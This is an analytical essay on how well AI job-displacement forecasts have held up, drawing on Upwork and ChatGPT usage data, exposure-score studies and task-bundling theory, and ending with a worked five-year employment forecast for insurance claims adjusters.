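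Almost all businesses report no effect of AI on employment, and salaried translators have lost ground only slowly to software that has been free for two decades. People who expect rapid diffusion have to explain both facts. One possible explanation for the translators is that the software became good enough only recently and employers take time to adjust, in which case the decline should be speeding up, as it did at Stack Overflow. But the number of translators and interpreters on American payrolls fell only about half as fast between 2023 and 2025 as between 2019 and 2023. These counts are slow to reflect changes, though, so they would hardly show a sharp fall that began in 2025.

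## Which predictions held and what that means for job forecasts

A forecaster has to predict which work AI will displace first and how fast. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a November 2026 report by Chin, Kala and colleagues, allows an unusually broad check of such predictions because it covers nearly every kind of work that clients buy on Upwork, a large freelance site. It compares what people ask ChatGPT to do with what clients ask Upwork freelancers to do.

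### ChatGPT use and freelance jobs in 63 kinds of work

Chin and colleagues took a sample of conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts, left out schoolwork, and had an AI model sort the rest into Upwork's own categories. For each of 63 categories they calculated two ratios:

use = share of ChatGPT conversations, second half of 2025 / share of Upwork posts, first half of 2023

growth = share of Upwork posts, second half of 2025 / share of Upwork posts, first half of 2023

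A category counts as heavily used if the first ratio is above 1, and it has gained share if the second is above 1. If people use ChatGPT instead of hiring freelancers, heavily used categories should lose share and lightly used ones should gain it. This happened in 43 of the 63 categories. Of the other 20, six were heavily used but gained share, and 14 were lightly used but lost share.

Content writing fits the pattern well. Its share of ChatGPT use was about three times its earlier share of Upwork posts, and over two years its posts fell more than twice as fast as posts across the site. People used ChatGPT relatively little for video and animation, and posts for that work grew by about a third relative to the site as a whole.

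If each of the 63 categories had an even chance of fitting the pattern, about 32 would fit, and 43 or more would fit only about 0.3% of the time. The number expected by chance may be somewhat higher, because chance produces more matches when most categories are lightly used and most gain share. For example, if 33 of the 43 matches were lightly used categories that gained share, chance alone would give about 35. Related categories also tend to move together, so the 63 categories amount to fewer than 63 independent tests. The pattern is probably real but not very strong.

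Upwork's 2023 share is the denominator in both ratios, so an unusual start to 2023 would weaken the pattern rather than create it. Suppose a category always has 2% of ChatGPT use and normally has 2% of Upwork posts, but had only 1.6% of posts in early 2023. Both ratios are then 2 / 1.6, or 1.25, and the category seems to be heavily used and growing. An unusually high share in early 2023 would make it seem lightly used and shrinking. Neither combination fits the pattern, so the true relationship may be a little stronger than the count suggests.

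A bigger limitation is that these are shares of a shrinking total. Posts on the whole site fell over the period that Chin and colleagues used for content writing. If the total fell by a quarter, a category that grew by a third relative to the total didn't grow at all:

1.33 × 0.75 ≈ 1

So a forecaster can't conclude from these figures that video editors have more work than before.

ChatGPT use is an imperfect measure of AI use. Web development made up only about 0.5% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations, but its share of Upwork posts fell by about two percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, more than any other category's. Many people who build websites with AI use specialized coding tools, which a sample of ChatGPT accounts would miss. The sample also includes personal conversations that may not replace paid work, such as questions about savings from someone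 who might never have hired a financial planner.

Chin and colleagues all work for OpenAI or Upwork. OpenAI would presumably rather not be known for putting freelancers out of work, and Upwork needs clients and investors to believe that freelancers have a future. These interests are more likely to have affected the report's wording than its counts. They stress that there is "not a simple substitution pattern", and 20 categories don't follow one, but more than two-thirds do. They don't claim that ChatGPT caused any of the changes. They measured its use at the end of the period, so the result shows that use and losses were correlated, but not that anyone could have predicted the losses in 2023.

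### How the earlier claims did

The early cases contradict the claim that AI displaces routine work before creative work. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers who worked with text lost more contracts than a comparison group that included data entry, which is highly routine work.

Routine office work hasn't been safe, though. Levanon, a labour economist, compared official employee counts for 2015–19 and 2023–25, adjusting for how fast each occupation's industries were growing. Employment of customer service representatives, of whom the United States has 2.9 million, went from growing 3.2% a year to shrinking 4.2%. Employment in art and design went from growing 2.8% to shrinking 2.7%. The forecasters were right that clerks were at risk, but wrong that artists would be safe for much longer.

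The evidence on whether novices lose work before experts is mixed. Employers have hired fewer young people in exposed occupations, but on Upwork the freelancers with the best records lost the most. One reason may be that an experienced freelancer often offers the same service as a beginner, but does it better, whereas an experienced employee does different work from a junior one. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young people's employment fell in occupations that rely on knowledge that people can write down, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge picked up on the job.

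Experiments help explain why experts can lose their advantage. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that in simple tasks AI mostly helps inexperienced people, partly because they hand in its output unchanged. In complex tasks, experiments have had conflicting results on who gains more.

The claim that people lose work only years after AI becomes able to do their tasks also has a mixed record. It isn't true as a general rule, because posts on Stack Overflow began to fall steadily about eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. But it has held up fairly well for employees so far, since total employment in exposed occupations has hardly suffered in four years.

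The evidence for the remaining claim, that work with high exposure scores loses demand first, is also mixed. Freelance markets with high scores lost more jobs than other markets, but the scores have been poor at distinguishing between office jobs.

### Exposure scores against later employment

Levanon ranked 29 groups of white-collar occupations by two exposure scores and compared the rankings with employment growth in 2023–25. If exposure predicted job losses, the correlation would be clearly negative. It was +0.05, practically zero, for the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and +0.28 for an older index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. On that index, the more exposed groups grew slightly faster, if anything.

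With 29 groups, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.37 to stand out from chance, so neither result rules out a weak negative relationship. The counts also leave out freelancers. Still, many studies use these scores to test whether AI is destroying jobs, and a study that finds no effect may have used a poor measure of who is at risk.

Studies that do find an effect have the opposite problem, because something other than AI may have caused it. In *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, Rai (2026) compared 773 occupations and found that the GPT-4 version of Eloundou and colleagues' scores correlates at +0.70 with how much mental ability an occupation requires and at −0.83 with how much manual ability it requires. The scores therefore come close to measuring how much of a job is desk work, so anything that hurts office workers will look like an effect of AI.

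Higher interest rates may be an example. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used American unemployment insurance claims and found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022. Exposure seemed to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release, but that effect was no longer significant once the analysis allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates. However, unemployment claims mostly miss people who never got a first job, whom AI seems most likely to have hurt.

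The temporary gains of exposed occupations during the pandemic can mislead in a similar way. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) estimates a negative effect of exposure on employment after 2022 when the data include the pandemic years. Without those years, the estimate is slightly positive (0.042, with a standard error of 0.114), and the true effect could easily be zero.

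It is therefore unsurprising that studies disagree. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes one by Eckhardt and Goldschlag in which unemployment rose less in more exposed occupations. But *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dominski and Lee linked each 10 extra points of exposure to a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points within about two years. This seems far too large to be an effect of AI. An occupation with 50 more points of exposure would have lost 28 to 42 points of employment, but in the payroll records of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has grown since late 2022.

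Job forecasts might improve if the scores counted how often people actually use AI for an occupation's tasks. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, cite a study in which these scores matched the government's employment projections, while the original scores didn't. But the projections are also forecasts, so the match doesn't show that the scores predict actual employment.

Usage also depends on who the users are. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations with Claude but only 3.4% of American employment. When Yin and Ogut replaced records of Claude's consumer version with records of business use and changed nothing else in their analysis, the estimated effect on employment changed sign. A more basic problem with inferring displacement from usage data is that workers who have already lost their jobs no longer appear among the users.

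Combining several scores looks more promising. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2023) tested older scores against unemployment between 2010 and 2020. Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained 0.1% of the variation across occupations, states and months, the best single score explained 10.7%, and all the scores together explained 29.1%. The test puts single scores at a disadvantage, because a fixed score can't explain why unemployment changes from month to month. The data also end before ChatGPT, and a combination of many scores may simply identify kinds of jobs that tend to have high unemployment.

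### Tasks that are easy to separate from a job

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, offer an explanation for why exposure is a poor guide to who loses work. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks and argue that its future depends on how much it costs to take out the tasks AI can do. The job shrinks if that cost is low (a weak bundle), but the worker keeps the whole job and uses AI as a tool if it is high (a strong bundle).

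Suppose a client pays a consultant $100 for a report, of which $60 is for a draft and $40 for advice based on it. AI can write the draft for $5. If the adviser needs another $10 worth of time to get to know a draft that someone else has produced, buying the two parts separately costs

5 + 40 + 10 = $55

and the client will probably do so. The consultant's fee falls from $100 to $40 plus whatever the extra time earns. But if the adviser would need $60 worth of time, the total is $105. The client is better off paying one person for everything, and that person can use AI to write the draft faster.

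The effect on income also depends on demand. If the consultant earns $50 on each report in the first case, clients would have to order twice as many reports at the new price to restore the old income. In Garicano and colleagues' model, separation hurts workers only if demand doesn't rise enough in response to the lower price.

In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano lists three things that make a bundle of tasks stronger. It may be hard to know in advance which tasks a customer will need. Doing one task may make a person better at another, as when a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better. And when several people produce a result together, it may be hard to tell who is responsible if something goes wrong.

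This fits the early casualties well. Homework answers and stock images were already sold on their own rather than bundled with other work, and translation agencies could separate the first draft from the checking. Comics were harder to replace than single illustrations because their pictures have to match.

It also fits some older cases. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation, but Silicon Continent reports that 1.6 million Americans still do this work and that the government expects their number to grow by 5% by 2034. The government expects the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks, whose work is easier to separate, to fall by 6%. *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) describes two kinds of clerk who lost much the same routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks' wages rose because of the work that remained, while inventory clerks' wages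 fell.

But Garicano and colleagues published their explanation in 2026, when most of these outcomes were already known. Once a job has shrunk, it is easy to decide that its bundle must have been weak. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) summarises a talk in which Garicano acknowledged a lack of good research on which bundles will survive.

Garicano uses customer service as an example of a strong bundle, because a routine call can turn delicate without warning. A Chinese company that has used its own AI model for two years still needs human agents for this reason. Yet customer service is the largest occupation in which Levanon found a sharp reversal. Perhaps most calls never become delicate, or companies accept worse service to save money. Levanon's figures also can't rule out that the jobs moved abroad. Until someone measures how often AI has to pass a call to a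 person, either a rise or a fall in employment could seem to fit the theory.

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows in a model that bundling can save the most expert job while eliminating the less expert one that used to include the automated task. For example, a senior lawyer who uses AI to search old cases keeps her job but may no longer need the junior who did the searching.

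The Upwork data are weak evidence that AI also creates larger bundles. Chin and colleagues found that fixed-price projects involving AI had budgets about 52% higher than other projects of the same kind in the same month. On hourly AI projects, the rate was only 1.5% higher, but freelancers worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. AI projects were also more likely to combine tasks that clients had rarely bought together before, though they contained only slightly more tasks on average. The comparison doesn't show that AI made any project bigger, since clients with large budgets may be more interested in AI.

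Predictions about new cases, made before the outcome is known, would test the bundle theory much better. Levanon has made one such prediction, that employment of claims adjusters, cost estimators, and compensation and benefits specialists should start to shrink within two to three years. All three occupations were still growing or roughly flat in the latest figures. His reasoning differs a little from Garicano's, because he looks for work that follows a procedure and whose result is easy to check.

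### A forecast for claims adjusters

Insurance claims adjusters work out how much an insurer should pay after a car crash or a burst pipe. A forecaster could predict their employment over five years by starting with what AI can do, as exposure scores do, and then asking four more questions. The percentages here are guesses to show the method.

| Question | Guess | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much of adjusters' work could AI do? | 70% | It can read policies, compare photographs and write reports, but not climb onto a roof |
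| How much of that can insurers separate from the rest? | 50% | A dented door is a complete case, but a disputed injury needs one person to follow it throughout |
| How much of *that* would they leave to AI despite the cost of errors? | 80% | Overpaying for a door is cheap, but wrongly refusing a claim can end in court |
| How far will they have got in five years? | 60% | Only the insurer can switch, and it has to change its systems and satisfy regulators |
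| How much will demand for the work grow? | 5% | There may be more claims, but cheaper adjusting doesn't cause more crashes |

Employment in five years, as a share of today's, is then

1.05 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.87

This is a fall of about 13%. If these guesses were right, a forecaster who treated 70% exposure as a 70% loss of jobs would be badly wrong, and so would one who expected no loss because insurers are slow.

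The guess about separability deserves the most work, because exposure scores don't measure it. Employment falls by about 6% if insurers can separate only 30% of what AI can do, and by about 20% if they can separate 70%. A forecaster could narrow this range by counting how many of a few hundred past claims an adjuster settled without visiting anyone, negotiating or asking a colleague for help.

The speed of the change depends on who can make the switch. If customers could replace adjusters on their own, as students replaced Chegg's experts, the 60% might be close to 100% and the fall would be about 24%. Demand could also rise unexpectedly, because people whose claims are refused can now ask a chatbot to write an appeal, and someone at the insurer has to deal with it.

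A 13% fall in adjuster jobs over five years is about 2.7% a year, which many insurers could achieve by not replacing everyone who leaves. The first sign would therefore be fewer openings rather than layoffs. Pay needs a separate forecast, since translators' rates fell much faster than the number of translators.

Writing down the separate guesses also makes a wrong forecast more useful. If insurers in 2031 settle half of all claims without a person but still employ as many adjusters, the forecaster was probably wrong about demand. If every adjuster uses AI but a person still handles each claim from start to finish, the mistake was about separability or the cost of errors, and it may also affect forecasts for cost estimators.
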